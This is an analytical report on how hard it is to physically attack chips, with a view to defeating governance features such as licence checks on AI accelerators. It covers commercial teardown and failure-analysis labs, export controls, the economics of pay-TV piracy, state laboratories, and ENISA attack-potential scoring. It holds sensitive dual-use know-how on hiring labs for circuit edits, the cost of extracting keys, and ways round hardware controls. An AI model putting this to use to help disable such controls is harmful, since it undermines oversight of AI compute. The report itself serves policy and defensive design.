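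Teardown firms can work quickly. In 2023 TechInsights, an Ottawa company that had merged with another teardown company, Chipworks, in 2016, identified the manufacturing process of the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro within about a week of the phone going on sale. On 11 December 2025 it published an analysis of the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max, which had launched in late November. Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) quotes TechInsights' finding that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had achieved "incremental but meaningful scaling" since its previous generation.

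That kind of finding takes only a week or two because measuring the manufacturing process is the easiest of the goals ranked by Vijayakumar and colleagues. The laboratory needs a cut through the die and good images of a few small areas. Judging by imaging times and error rates for other chips, recovering the circuit of a security block would probably take weeks to months, and a whole accelerator much longer. The speed of a teardown report is therefore a poor guide to how soon the same firm could extract a key.

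Security evaluation laboratories do the work that most resembles an attack. They use FIBs, lasers and probing stations to try to get secrets out of a chip, usually because its maker wants a certificate. The maker often supplies design documents and samples, so the laboratory can skip much of the identification phase. The laboratory works within a budget and normally keeps the details secret. Its staff may be among the most capable attackers outside governments, but a published certificate doesn't show how close they came to succeeding.

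### Whether a customer can order an attack

A customer can order many of the steps from a commercial laboratory. EAG illustrates a typical job in which its operators cut into a chip from the back and build a pad for a probing needle. It recommends that a laboratory that edits circuits also be able to open packages and probe the edited chips. An attacker who wanted to record a key from a wire would need the same services.

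Any screening of customers seems to come mainly from the way the business works, since no general American or European law appears to require a laboratory to ask who designed a chip. The operator typically navigates with the designer's layout files, so a customer who can't supply them has to explain why. A laboratory that depends on chipmakers' business would also risk losing it by attacking their products. Both are reasons to expect refusals, but there are no public figures on how often they happen.

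Imaging orders are harder for laboratories to screen than orders to edit a chip. A patent investigation needs the same pictures as an attack, and a laboratory wouldn't expect either customer to have the designer's files. A request to rewire the security block of someone else's chip while keeping it running would be much more conspicuous, and a request to do this to hundreds of accelerators would be even more so. Respectable laboratories are therefore more likely to help an attacker with the identification phase, perhaps without knowing it, than with the exploitation phase.

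Failure-analysis firms operate wherever the chip industry does, including the United States, Europe, Taiwan, Singapore and China, so a Chinese customer can buy much of this work without sending a chip abroad. The Taiwanese firms MA-tek and iST have laboratories in mainland China, and Cellixsoft, a company in Beijing, sells chip analysis and its own software for recovering circuits from images. Nobody has published success rates for circuit edits by Chinese laboratories on 5-nanometre-class chips, so their ability at this most difficult step is unknown.

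### Which instruments fall under export controls

The United States began controlling exports of some of the equipment for this work in September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added electron microscopes designed for imaging chips, and software that turns their images into a multilayer layout or a netlist, citing the use of both in reverse engineering. Exporters need a licence for every destination unless an exception applies, such as the one for countries with equivalent controls. Officials refuse licences for China, Russia and other countries of concern by default.

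The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, shows that the instruments for touching and altering chips face much looser rules.

| Item | Main reason for control | Effect on sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electron microscope designed for chip imaging | National security and regional stability | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Software that turns microscope images into a netlist | National security and regional stability | Licence needed, normally refused |
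| FIB designed for chip repair or analysis | Anti-terrorism | No licence needed on this ground |
| Electron-beam or laser prober for running chips | Anti-terrorism | No licence needed on this ground |

The anti-terrorism controls apply to a short list of countries that doesn't include China. Other rules, such as those on military buyers and advanced chip factories, can still block a sale.

The looser control on FIBs makes sense if the aim is to stop companies from copying American designs, which is how the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the controls. It makes less sense for protecting a governance feature, because disabling a licence check takes far fewer images than copying a design but may also take a circuit edit, which is done with a FIB.

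Even the stricter control is narrow, covering only microscopes that have all six listed features, including the ability to position the sample to within 30 nanometres and to store images of more than 200 million pixels. A typical chip image is 10,000 pixels on each side, or 100 million in total. A good general-purpose microscope may therefore be exempt and still be able to image a small security block, though joining the pictures would take more work. American export rules also generally exclude software that anyone can download, such as the wire-recognition model from Gehrmann and colleagues.

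Europe has followed with its own controls. The EU's updated list took effect on 15 November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. It includes specialised electron microscopes, according to the legal news site Mondaq, which also reports that similar British rules were due to take effect on 16 December 2025. These controls should make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to expand with the best new Western microscopes, but they don't affect the instruments it already has.

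### China's ban on TechInsights

China put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list, as Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reported on 9 October 2025. The listing bars the company from trading with China or making new investments there. It also forbids people and organisations in China from doing business or cooperating with the company, and in particular from sending it data or sensitive information. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, records that the ban covers TechInsights and nine subsidiaries, and gives no date for its removal.

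China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the listed entities of cooperating with Taiwan on military technology, making "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. It accused several entities together, so it isn't clear which accusations apply to TechInsights. The ministry's statement doesn't mention Huawei.

Press reports linked China's blacklisting of TechInsights to its teardowns of Huawei chips. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) says that since 2023 TechInsights had played a key role in uncovering Huawei's secrets and its continued reliance on foreign chips. MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) notes that the ban followed a teardown of Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C. The teardowns are a plausible motive, but the evidence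 is mostly timing.

The case shows that a private laboratory can obtain and open a rival country's AI accelerator, at least to find out who made its parts. The ban didn't stop the company from analysing Chinese chips, since the Kirin 9030 report came out two months later. But the Kirin 9030 is a phone chip, and anyone can buy a phone in a shop and post it to Canada. A government could make it harder to obtain an accelerator that a few large customers keep in guarded data centres, although those customers would be the ones likely to attack a governance feature.

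### What pay-television pirates paid for

Pay television is the best-documented case of criminals profiting from invasive work. A satellite broadcaster sends the same encrypted signal to everyone, so every subscriber's smartcard must be able to obtain the same key to decrypt a programme. Broadcasters also gave each card its own identity, but the secrets the cards shared were often enough to make a working clone.

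Court cases give some idea of the money at stake. In 2002 the French broadcaster Canal+ sued NDS, a rival supplier of smartcard security, for more than $1 billion in damages, alleging that NDS had extracted the code from Canal+ cards and let it reach pirates. NDS denied this, and Canal+ later dropped the case as part of a business deal. The amount claimed is not evidence of what pirates earned.

The American broadcaster EchoStar made similar accusations, and its case reached a jury in California in 2008. NDS acknowledged that its laboratory in Israel had reverse-engineered EchoStar's card, and said such work was normal in the industry. Tarnovsky, who later broke the Infineon chip, testified that NDS had employed him but denied leaking EchoStar's code. The jury rejected most of EchoStar's claims and awarded it about $1,500. The case shows that the security companies had laboratories able to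 break each other's cards, though it doesn't establish that NDS supplied the pirates. Criminals didn't need to build their own laboratory if they could hire somebody from the trade or get hold of a laboratory's results.

Stolen internal documents could save attackers even more work. In 2003 American prosecutors charged a student, Igor Serebryany, with stealing confidential papers about the broadcaster DirecTV's newest smartcard. He had found them while working for a document-copying service during a lawsuit, and had sent them to a website used by pirates. Prosecutors said the card had cost about $25 million to develop. He pleaded guilty. The papers contained details that an attacker would normally have to learn by opening chips, though they were not a finished attack.

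The law didn't always deter sellers. Canadian courts disagreed over whether people could legally decode American satellite channels that no Canadian company was licensed to sell, until the Supreme Court decided in 2002 that they could not. Before then, some Canadian dealers sold decoding equipment openly, which made it much easier to find customers.

The broadcasters' most effective defence was that they could change the system after the pirates had sold their cards. In January 2001 DirecTV transmitted a command that permanently disabled a large share of the pirate cards in use, around 100,000 by some accounts. It had sent the code in small pieces over the preceding weeks. Pirates therefore had to recover their costs before the next countermeasure, and customers whose cards were disabled might not buy another.

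### Services that copy protected microcontrollers

Firms in China and elsewhere advertise that they can read the program out of a locked microcontroller. The customer typically sends one or more samples and receives the program as a file or on new chips. Some customers have a legitimate reason, such as repairing an old machine whose manufacturer has closed. Others want to copy a competitor's product.

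Advertised prices usually range from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, depending on the chip. That is too little to pay for a new invasive attack. At the University of Washington's rates, $1,000 would buy about two hours on a FIB with a staff member, and Tarnovsky needed six months. So sellers must mostly be repeating known attacks, many of which probably need only cheap electrical faults or light.

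The evidence is weak because advertisements don't prove that a service works. There seem to be no independent tests of how often these firms succeed or how many chips they ruin. A long list of supported models may include chips the seller has never tried. Still, the trade has lasted many years, so it would be unwise to assume that a commodity microcontroller's read protection will stop a competitor with a few thousand dollars.

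The services also sell programs that are the same in every unit of a product, so their prices are weak evidence of what it would cost to attack a modern accelerator in which each chip has a different key.

### When an attack makes money

A criminal has to recover the cost of the first success from later sales. If the first success costs F, each sale brings in v and each sale costs c to supply, the number of sales needed to break even is

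N = F / (v − c)

If c is larger than v, every sale loses money, so the attack can never make a profit. The table uses Tarnovsky's $200,000 estimate for the smartcards. The $5 million figure for an accelerator and all the sale prices are assumptions.

| What the criminal sells | First success | Income per sale | Cost per sale | Sales to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of a smartcard with shared secrets | $200,000 | $100 | $10 | 2,223 |
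| Smartcards that each need seven hours of FIB work | $200,000 | $100 | $3,200 | Never |
| An attestation key shared by all accelerators of one model, priced per chip | $5 million | $1,000 | Almost nothing | 5,000 |
| Accelerators unlocked one at a time | $5 million | $20,000 | $6,500 | 371 |

The first two rows show why shared secrets attracted pirates. Profit also depended on how long the cards kept working. In the first case, a pirate who sold 500 cards a month would need about four and a half months to break even. If the broadcaster disabled the cards after three months, the pirate would have recovered only $135,000 of the $200,000.

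The seller of a shared attestation key might need only one customer, since a single large data centre can have 5,000 accelerators. But that customer could give the key to others for free, and the manufacturer could revoke it after finding out. Revocation would affect every honest owner of the same model, so the manufacturer might hesitate.

The last row shows why the lesson of pay television shouldn't be applied too broadly. Chip-by-chip work can't pay on a $100 smartcard, but an accelerator is worth hundreds of times as much. At the assumed values of $10,000 locked and $30,000 unlocked, unlocking an accelerator adds $20,000. If 80% of edits succeed, each success takes an average of 1.25 attempts, for which the criminal pays about $4,000, and loses a quarter of a locked chip on average, or $2,500. Breaking even would take about 3,200 hours on the FIB, or more than a year and a half of normal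 working hours on one machine.

The result depends heavily on the success rate. At 40%, each success would cost $8,000 in laboratory time and, on average, one and a half ruined chips, together worth $15,000. That total of $23,000 is more than the $20,000 gain, so the business would lose money however many chips it sold. A designer could therefore deter a profit-seeking attacker by making the edit fail more often, even if it remained possible.

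A criminal group would also have trouble finding a laboratory to do the work. Unlocking 371 accelerators at an 80% success rate would take about 464 attempts, far more than the tens of chips in a normal job. The group would have to find a laboratory that would not question the order, or buy a machine and hire an operator.

A fault attack that fitted on a modchip would be far more attractive. If each modchip cost $100 and no accelerators were ruined, the same $5 million investment would break even after 252 sales, and no sale would require FIB time.

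## What is publicly known about state laboratories

Governments don't publish what their laboratories can do to other people's chips. The direct evidence is a few leaked pages about American work on Apple processors, some Cold War intelligence reports, and the history of an encryption chip that the US government designed. None of it describes work after 2013 or work on chips with features as small as a current AI accelerator's.

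### The leaked talks on Apple's A4

The Intercept (2015) published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), about a secret annual conference called the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree. The CIA centre that conducts covert cyberattacks sponsored it from 2006. Speakers explained how to bypass the security of commercial electronics.

Two talks in March 2011 dealt with the A4, the processor in the iPhone 4 and the first iPad. Apple puts two keys into each A4, one unique to the device and one, the group key, that is the same in every A4. The group key decrypts the startup software, so anyone who has it can search that software for flaws to exploit across the whole product line.

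The abstract of *Secure key extraction by physical de-processing of Apple's A4 processor* proposes taking the chip apart to find the group key and read it. The presenters apparently had no design files, and describe the A4's design as closely held. Outside reverse-engineering reports had concluded that Samsung made the chip, so they planned to compare it with known Samsung products to work out what kind of memory held the key and where. They thought the key was most likely in electronic fuses, which an electron microscope can usually read. Every A4 held the same group key, so they could ruin one phone and continue on another.

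*Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor* describes a parallel attempt that left the phone working. That team measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it encrypted data and tried to work out the key from small variations in them.

Neither abstract reports success; both include the words "if successful" and promise an account of progress so far. CIO's *Snowden docs show CIA's attempts to defeat Apple device security* also found it unclear whether anyone had recovered the key. A listing for 2012, Sandia National Laboratories' *Apple A4/A5 Application Processors Analysis*, has no abstract, only an instruction to make contact for details. The extra secrecy in 2012 is consistent with success, but also with unfinished work on a newer chip.

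Sandia is a US nuclear weapons laboratory that a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran for the government at the time. The 2012 listing names Sandia, but the presenters' names are blacked out in both 2011 abstracts. The Intercept attributes the Apple research to Sandia in general terms, which is plausible, but the two abstracts alone don't establish it.

Academics later showed that the power-analysis route could have worked. In *Let's Take it Offline*, Lisovets, Knichel and colleagues (2021) extracted the unique key from an iPhone 4 in three weeks, using a publicly known flaw in the startup code to make the chip encrypt data they chose. They called it the first publicly reported attack of this kind on an iPhone. They say the procedure for the group key would be identical, because the same circuit uses either key. A year later tihmstar (2022), who describes hacking Apple devices as a hobby, gave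 a talk on attacking both keys.

This does not establish that the CIA's partners had a ten-year lead, because publication dates are a poor measure of skill. Few academics had a reason to spend weeks on a group key that only decrypts firmware, and the 2011 team may have failed. Nobody seems to have published a physical extraction from the A4, so there is no public result to compare the other attempt with.

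The Intercept also reported on a related project in the secret US intelligence budget. The project had $35 million and more than 200 staff in 2012, and aimed to develop new capabilities against 50 commercial security products by the end of 2013. If one year's resources were spread evenly over the 50 products, each would get about four people for a year and $700,000. That is several times the six months and $200,000 Tarnovsky spent on the Infineon chip, but it is still a small team. The project also covered software and network attacks, so only part of the money can have been spent on chips.

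### Soviet copies of Western chips

The Soviet Union reverse-engineered chips for decades, mainly to manufacture them. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) reports that the engineer Boris Malin returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on sale. The official in charge of Soviet microelectronics ordered an exact copy within three months. Removing the cover and tracing the pattern under a microscope was easy compared with mastering more than 300 manufacturing steps from scratch. A team of 250 people worked from 1962 to 1965 to set up pilot production, and factory production began in earnest only in 1969.

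By the 1980s the Soviet Union routinely copied Western chips. *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), from the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, enclosed a US government paper which stated that most Soviet chips could be traced to a Western original. One Soviet processor was a modified Intel 8080A, and its part number contained the American one. The Pentagon released the paper to warn about Soviet technology theft, so it had a reason to stress Soviet success. However, the CIA's secret report *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) also states that many Soviet microprocessors, and probably most, were modeled on American chips.

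The CIA estimated that Soviet microprocessors were four to six years behind American ones. Soviet engineers copied American designs but had to adapt them to their own factories, so the delay includes redesign and manufacturing as well as analysis. It is therefore a poor measure of how quickly a Soviet laboratory could take a chip apart. An attacker who wants to read a key or disable a licence check can skip the manufacturing, which was the hardest part for the Soviets.

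The paper that Gates circulated also predicted that reverse engineering would soon become difficult, because people would have to track hundreds of thousands of connections in newer chips and understand how they fitted together. That underestimated what software could do. *Tamper Resistance*, a 1996 conference paper by Anderson and Kuhn, reported that a Cambridge University laboratory had reverse-engineered Intel's 80386, which had about 275,000 transistors, in two weeks. Such jobs usually took about six samples. Today's accelerators have hundreds of thousands of times as many transistors as the 80386, so the prediction may yet come true for whole chips, but a security block is a much smaller target.

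### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the chip that became known as Clipper, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. Each chip had a unique key, and two government-appointed agents each held half of a copy of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data that officials could use to identify the chip, obtain the two halves of its key and recover the key for that call. The cryptographer Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government encouraged companies to use the chip by letting them freely export products containing it, unlike other products with strong encryption.

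As with a governance feature, the owner of the device had a reason to defeat the scheme. Anyone who learned the encryption algorithm, Skipjack, could build a compatible device without the access for officials, so the NSA classified the algorithm and relied on the hardware to hide it. *Clipper Chip Technology*, a technical sheet dated 30 April 1993, describes the chip, which cost $26 with its keys installed, as resistant to reverse engineering by "a very sophisticated, well funded adversary".

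The government invited five outside experts to review the scheme. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) describe running statistical tests on the algorithm and looking for known weaknesses. They found no significant risk that anyone would break it within 30 to 40 years. They examined the hardware much less. NSA staff briefed them on how the chips resisted reverse engineering, and one reviewer, Walter Tuchman, looked into this further. The report gives no result from his work, doesn't mention anyone trying to open a chip and read its contents, and leaves the wider system to a final report.

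According to Anderson and Kuhn, the factory made the chip from an unclassified pattern, and a programming machine added the secret parts afterwards by changing the state of tiny amorphous silicon links, an early kind of antifuse. Oscillators scattered over the chip were meant to confuse electromagnetic measurements. After seeing published electron-microscope pictures of this type of link, Anderson and Kuhn concluded that an attacker could, with enough effort, recover the secrets by cutting the chip into sections.

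They also wrote that they were "reliably informed" that at least one American chipmaker had reverse-engineered Clipper soon after its launch. In an earlier paper, *Tamperproofing of Chip Cards*, Anderson named the company as Intel and said the results had been classified. Both statements are second-hand and may come from the same person, so they are weak evidence.

Clipper's reputation suffered from a simpler attack that needed no microscope. In 1994 Blaze showed that only a 16-bit checksum protected the data block that let officials unlock calls. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make encrypted calls that officials couldn't unlock. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, which removed the main reason to attack the hardware.

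In 2009 Travis Goodspeed opened a Clipper chip and photographed the die, according to the Crypto Museum, but a photograph doesn't show the state of the links. The claim that Clipper could resist a well-funded adversary, which the government had asked the public to trust, therefore seems never to have been tested publicly.

### What a state can add to rented instruments

A company with a few million dollars can rent much of the equipment a state would use. The table separates what is documented about a state's other advantages from what people reasonably assume.

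| Advantage | Documented | Inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff and machines in parallel | More than 200 people on one US project | How many FIBs and microscopes any state laboratory has |
| Samples | Soviet agencies collected thousands of pieces of Western electronics | A state would sacrifice hundreds of accelerators |
| Patience | Seven years from the start of pilot work to production of the first Soviet copies | Years of work on one accelerator |
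| Secrecy | Classified talks, budgets and algorithms | Working attacks that the manufacturer never hears about |
| Design files | Theft of SIM-card keys and weapons documents | Theft or legal seizure of an accelerator's layout |
| Insiders | Soviet Bloc spying on Western defence contractors | Help from staff at a chip designer or factory |
| Domestic chip industry | Soviet factories adapted and made the copies | Chipmakers lending engineers and instruments for an attack |

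Working in parallel helps most with repetitive jobs, such as imaging many areas or repeating a known edit. A thousand chips at seven hours each would take one FIB 7,000 hours, but 20 machines running 16 hours a day would finish in about three weeks. Every shift would need trained operators, who may be harder to find than the money. Parallel work helps less with achieving the first success, because each experiment depends on what the last one showed, but a large laboratory can still try several methods at once.

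A state laboratory could afford many samples. A hundred accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $3 million, less than a tenth of the US project's 2012 budget. Buying more samples doesn't help, though, if the target is a key that exists in only one chip.

Design files would probably make the biggest difference to a circuit edit. With them, a state laboratory could work like a chipmaker's own contractor.

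States have stolen comparable secrets. The Intercept describes how the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, got into the internal network of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and took large numbers of encryption keys. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union set aside about half a billion rubles a year to buy or steal foreign military and dual-use technology, including documents. The paper that Gates circulated estimates that this sum was worth $1.4 billion in 1980. The public record doesn't show a state stealing a chip's layout and then using it for an invasive attack, although each step is well documented in other settings.

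A government can sometimes get a chip's design files by asking the designer for them. Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese chip designer would find it difficult to refuse. But that doesn't give China the layout of an accelerator designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. The United States is in a better position to obtain such files legally, but it is also less likely to want to attack a governance feature that it required. Being in the same country as the designer doesn't guarantee access either, since the A4 presenters apparently lacked the design files of an American company's processor.

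A state that can steal keys may not need a laboratory. The Gemalto operation collected SIM card keys in bulk without opening any cards. If an accelerator's manufacturer kept copies of its chips' private keys, a state would probably attack the manufacturer's network before it bought an ion beam to extract the keys from the chips. To defeat a licence meter by theft, it would have to steal the regulator's signing key instead.

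A domestic chip industry provides trained people as well as instruments. Sandia makes its own specialised chips, so it has staff who understand manufacturing and failure analysis. Any claim that the Chinese government uses its country's commercial laboratories for secret attacks is an inference, although it would be odd for a government interested in such attacks to ignore them.

### How large a secret lead could be

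A government can stay well ahead of published research, as GCHQ did in cryptography. Its mathematicians had worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption by 1973, before academics published theirs, and GCHQ kept this secret until 1997. A smaller example from chip analysis is a "recently declassified" Sandia technique, described by Anderson and Kuhn, that shines an infrared laser through the back of the die to read the state of individual transistors. They don't say how long it had been secret, but at least one useful method existed in a state laboratory before outsiders could read about it.

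The published record is also heavily skewed by selection. Academics publish attacks that work on chips they can afford and are allowed to discuss, whereas a state laboratory has strong reasons to hide its best results. The maker of a chip that a state has broken may never find out. The absence of published attacks beyond a certain process node is therefore poor evidence that no secret ones exist.

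But the cryptography precedent doesn't apply well to microscopes. A mathematician can make a breakthrough with pencil and paper and keep it secret, while an invasive laboratory needs ion sources, lenses and detectors, and probably buys most of them from the same few companies as everyone else. It also faces the same limit on what infrared light can resolve in silicon, although classified methods may extract more information from the blurred signal.

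The chip industry also spends heavily on the same problems. Intel, TSMC and NVIDIA have to find faults in their newest products, and a delay can cost them far more than the $35 million that the US project received in 2012. Their engineers publish some of their difficulties, such as lining up optical images with the layout. A state laboratory that had secretly solved these problems would be ahead of the companies that make the chips. That is possible, but the general reputation of intelligence agencies is not enough evidence for it.

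The A4 abstracts are some evidence against a large lead. About a year after the chip went on sale, the physical team was still working out where the key was. The abstracts also describe the intelligence community as "highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws", many of them public. This evidence is limited, because the presenters had a reason to stress the problem their work would solve, and another team might already have had the key without telling them.

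Secrecy also slows down the laboratories that practise it. In a 1985 report, the CIA blamed Soviet compartmentalisation for restricting the flow of information and causing "much duplication of work". A laboratory that can't discuss its failures with outsiders will repeat some of theirs. But it can still read everything that academics and companies publish, so secrecy slows it down less than it slows its competitors.

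State laboratories are probably close to industry on resolution and on the smallest features they can cut. They could be much further ahead at tasks that industry has little reason to practise. A chipmaker debugging its own product doesn't have to get past an active shield, stop a chip from erasing its keys, locate circuits without a layout or repeat an edit on a thousand chips. Published failure-analysis limits are a poor guide to what a state can do at these tasks, and a patient team with plenty of samples could improve at all of them without any new physics. A designer should therefore trust a shield or an alarm less against a state than the published attacks alone would suggest.

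The evidence is thinnest for China, whose laboratories matter most if the aim is to control exported accelerators. Most of the recent evidence on the United States comes from Snowden's leaks, and no comparable leak covers Chinese work on chips. In the mid-1990s Anderson thought the American and Chinese governments had the most experience at breaking chips. He had heard that China used simpler equipment and spent months instead of weeks on each job. He also advised designers to assume that a NATO government or China could completely break a smartcard within weeks. His opinion was informed, but it is about 30 years old and concerned much simpler chips. The Chinese state could today do at least what Chinese chipmakers and commercial laboratories have described in published work, but nothing public shows how much more it could do.

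## Scoring the effort an attack needs

European certification of smart cards uses a points system to compare attacks that differ in time, skill and equipment. The total is called the attack potential, and more points mean more effort. The rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (version 2, February 2025), a document from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It is part of the EUCC, the EU's certification scheme for security products.

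A testing laboratory looks for ways to break a product, scores each complete attack, and rates the product by the easiest one. The manufacturer can dispute the score. If the two can't agree, the certification body decides.

### The factors and their points

The laboratory scores the identification and exploitation phases separately, then adds the two scores. For the exploitation phase, it assumes that a different attacker follows written instructions from whoever found the attack.

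| Elapsed time | Identification | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| Over four months | 6 | 10 |

The laboratory may use the last row only if it can extrapolate the time from measurements. Time spent repeating the attack on each further chip scores more points than the same time spent finding the attack.

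Four of the other factors work in a similar way. The first number is for identification and the second for exploitation.

| Factor | Levels and points |
| --- | --- |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, expert in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0/0, under a non-disclosure agreement 2/2, limited to certain teams 4/3, strictly need-to-know 6/5, known to a few individuals 9/not practical |
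| Samples | Under 10 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
| Open samples | Not needed or public 0, under a non-disclosure agreement 2, tightly limited 5, never leave the developer 9 (identification only) |

An expert can invent or adapt attacks, whereas a proficient attacker can only follow existing procedures. Anyone who can operate a FIB also counts as an expert, even if the attack is well known. Open samples are special chips on which the laboratory can run its own test software or switch off some defences. A laboratory that uses them scores the attack both with and without them, and normally keeps the lower total.

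The sixth factor is equipment, which ENISA sorts mainly by purchase price, new or refurbished.

| Category | Price | Typical tools | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Up to €10,000 | Ultraviolet lamps, voltage-fault equipment, simple microscopes and oscilloscopes, PCs, a high-end graphics card | 1/2 |
| Specialised | €10,000 to €200,000 | Laser and electromagnetic fault benches, microprobing stations, chemical and plasma etching, low-end electron microscopes and FIBs | 3/4 |
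| Bespoke | Over €200,000 | High-end electron microscopes, FIBs and emission microscopes, chip reverse-engineering workstations | 5/6 |
| Multiple bespoke | | Different kinds of bespoke equipment for different steps | 7/8 |

The total then determines the product's class.

| Points for the easiest attack | The product resists attackers whose potential is |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 15 | No rating |
| 16 to 20 | Basic |
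| 21 to 24 | Enhanced-basic |
| 25 to 30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

A product can be in the top class even though the laboratory knows how to break it, as long as the easiest attack scores at least 31.

Falling equipment prices can lower a product's rating. In one of ENISA's worked examples, a basic laser attack on an exposed die scores 18 with a specialised laser bench. The laser system used to break the RP2350 cost under €1,000, which is in the price range of standard equipment. If a similar system were good enough for the attack in ENISA's example, the score would fall to 14 and the product would drop from "basic" to "no rating".

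### Two attacks scored

No certification body seems to have published a score for Tarnovsky's 2010 attack on the Infineon chip or for the 2025 antifuse extraction. The scores below are this report's unofficial estimates, made by applying the current rules to the published accounts.

| Factor | Infineon, identification | Infineon, exploitation | Antifuse, identification | Antifuse, exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
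| Elapsed time | 5 (six months) | 3 (six or seven hours) | 3 (one to two weeks) | 4 (one to two days) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 4 (expert) | 5 (expert) | 4 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) | 0 | 0 (public) | 0 |
| Samples | 2 (under 100) | 0 (under 10) | 0 (under 10) | 0 (under 10) |
| Equipment | 5 (bespoke) | 6 (bespoke) | 5 (bespoke) | 6 (bespoke) |
| Open samples | 0 | Not applicable | 0 | Not applicable |
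| Subtotal | 17 | 13 | 13 | 14 |

The Infineon attack scores 30 and the antifuse extraction 27, so both are in the "moderate" class.

The number for samples is the least certain part of the Infineon score, because neither Route Fifty nor Wilson says how many chips Tarnovsky used. The score for elapsed time is more certain than it looks. Time spent developing a technique no longer counts once a certification body considers the technique mature, and Tarnovsky's side attributed about four of the six months to obstacles common to all small chips. Even without those four months, the remaining two would still earn 5 points.

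The antifuse score has better evidence behind it. Zonenberg and colleagues looked for a chip that anyone could buy without a non-disclosure agreement and program themselves, so the attack needed neither confidential documents nor open samples. The estimate of one to two weeks assumes a skilled attacker who already knows the general technique. The team reported its attack to Raspberry Pi in September 2024, the month after the contest opened, so its work took less than two months. Counting that as more than a month would raise the total to 29, which is still "moderate".

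The 27 points apply only to this attack. The RP2350's rating depends on the easiest attack against it, and the voltage attacks used much cheaper equipment and would probably score lower.

### Which judgments change the result

| Change to one judgment | Infineon | Antifuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores as above | 30, moderate | 27, moderate |
| Finding the attack took over 100 chips | 31, high | Not plausible |
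| A new operator needs more than a day per chip | 31, high | 27, moderate (already assumed) |
| Finding the attack took expertise in several fields | 32, high | 29, moderate |
| All the equipment counts as specialised | 26, moderate | 23, enhanced-basic |
| All the chips share the secret | 17, basic | 13, no rating |
| Unrelated random data is stored beside the key | Not applicable | High |

The Infineon attack scores one point below the top class, and any of three reasonable changes would add that point. The chips cost pennies each, yet counting 110 broken chips instead of 90 would be enough to put the chip in the top class. Tarnovsky's six or seven hours per chip also came after months of practice, and somebody working from his notes would probably be slower. There is also a good case for counting expertise in several fields, since his slides list FIB edits, microprobing, working out the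 processor type from running code, and fault injection.

The equipment rating is harder to settle. ENISA lets laboratories reconsider the "bespoke" label if an attacker can rent the instrument, and universities rent out FIBs. Zonenberg and colleagues used an FEI Strata 235, an older model that might sell second-hand for less than €200,000. But equipment also counts as bespoke if an attack needs several clearly different specialised benches, and both attacks needed other equipment besides the FIB. An evaluator could defend either rating, and the choice changes each total by four points.

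How the keys are stored affects the score far more than any of this. If every chip holds the same secret, the exploitation phase gets no points, and the score for the antifuse extraction falls to 13. If each chip has its own key and unrelated random data sits in the other half of each antifuse pair, the published attack leaves about 3 × 10²⁶ possible keys. ENISA requires a complete attack, so a laboratory would have to explain how to find the remaining bits. No one could search that many keys in a useful time, which makes the attack "not practical" and automatically puts the memory in the top class. The same memory could therefore fall in the lowest class or the highest, at least until somebody finds a way to read the two halves separately.

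### What the method gets right

The smart-card rules derive from the general Common Criteria method, which doesn't separate identification from exploitation. Smart-card evaluators added the distinction because a published attack can take much less effort to repeat than to discover. The distinction is just as useful for AI accelerators.

The rule on master keys is also sound. It lowers the scores in the two examples by 13 and 14 points, more than any plausible disagreement about skill or equipment could change them. A designer could gain those points by replacing a shared key with a unique key for each chip, without adding a shield or a sensor, but this works only for secrets that can differ between chips.

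Difficult packaging can also raise the score. ENISA scores the same basic laser attack at 18 on an exposed die, 21 if another package sits on top, and 24 if the chip is glued to a second chip that it needs to function. The extra points apply only if the manufacturer claims the package as part of the product's security. A flip-chip package that the attacker can open from the back adds no points, but another die stacked on an accelerator's logic die might add several.

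### Where it falls short for AI accelerators

The top class, "high", has no upper limit. Suppose that working out how to disable a licence check on a leading-edge accelerator takes more than four months, experts in several fields and several kinds of bespoke equipment. Suppose also that an expert can then repeat the attack within a week per chip, using the same equipment. Even if it needs only public information and fewer than ten samples, that attack scores 36. An attack that needed ten years of preparation might get the same score, because the time scale stops at four months. ENISA suggests three to five years as a general limit beyond which an attack is no longer practical, but that limit reflects how often card issuers replace their cards. Almost any circuit edit on a modern accelerator would be rated "high", so the rating doesn't distinguish an edit that a state could make next year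 from one it couldn't make at all.

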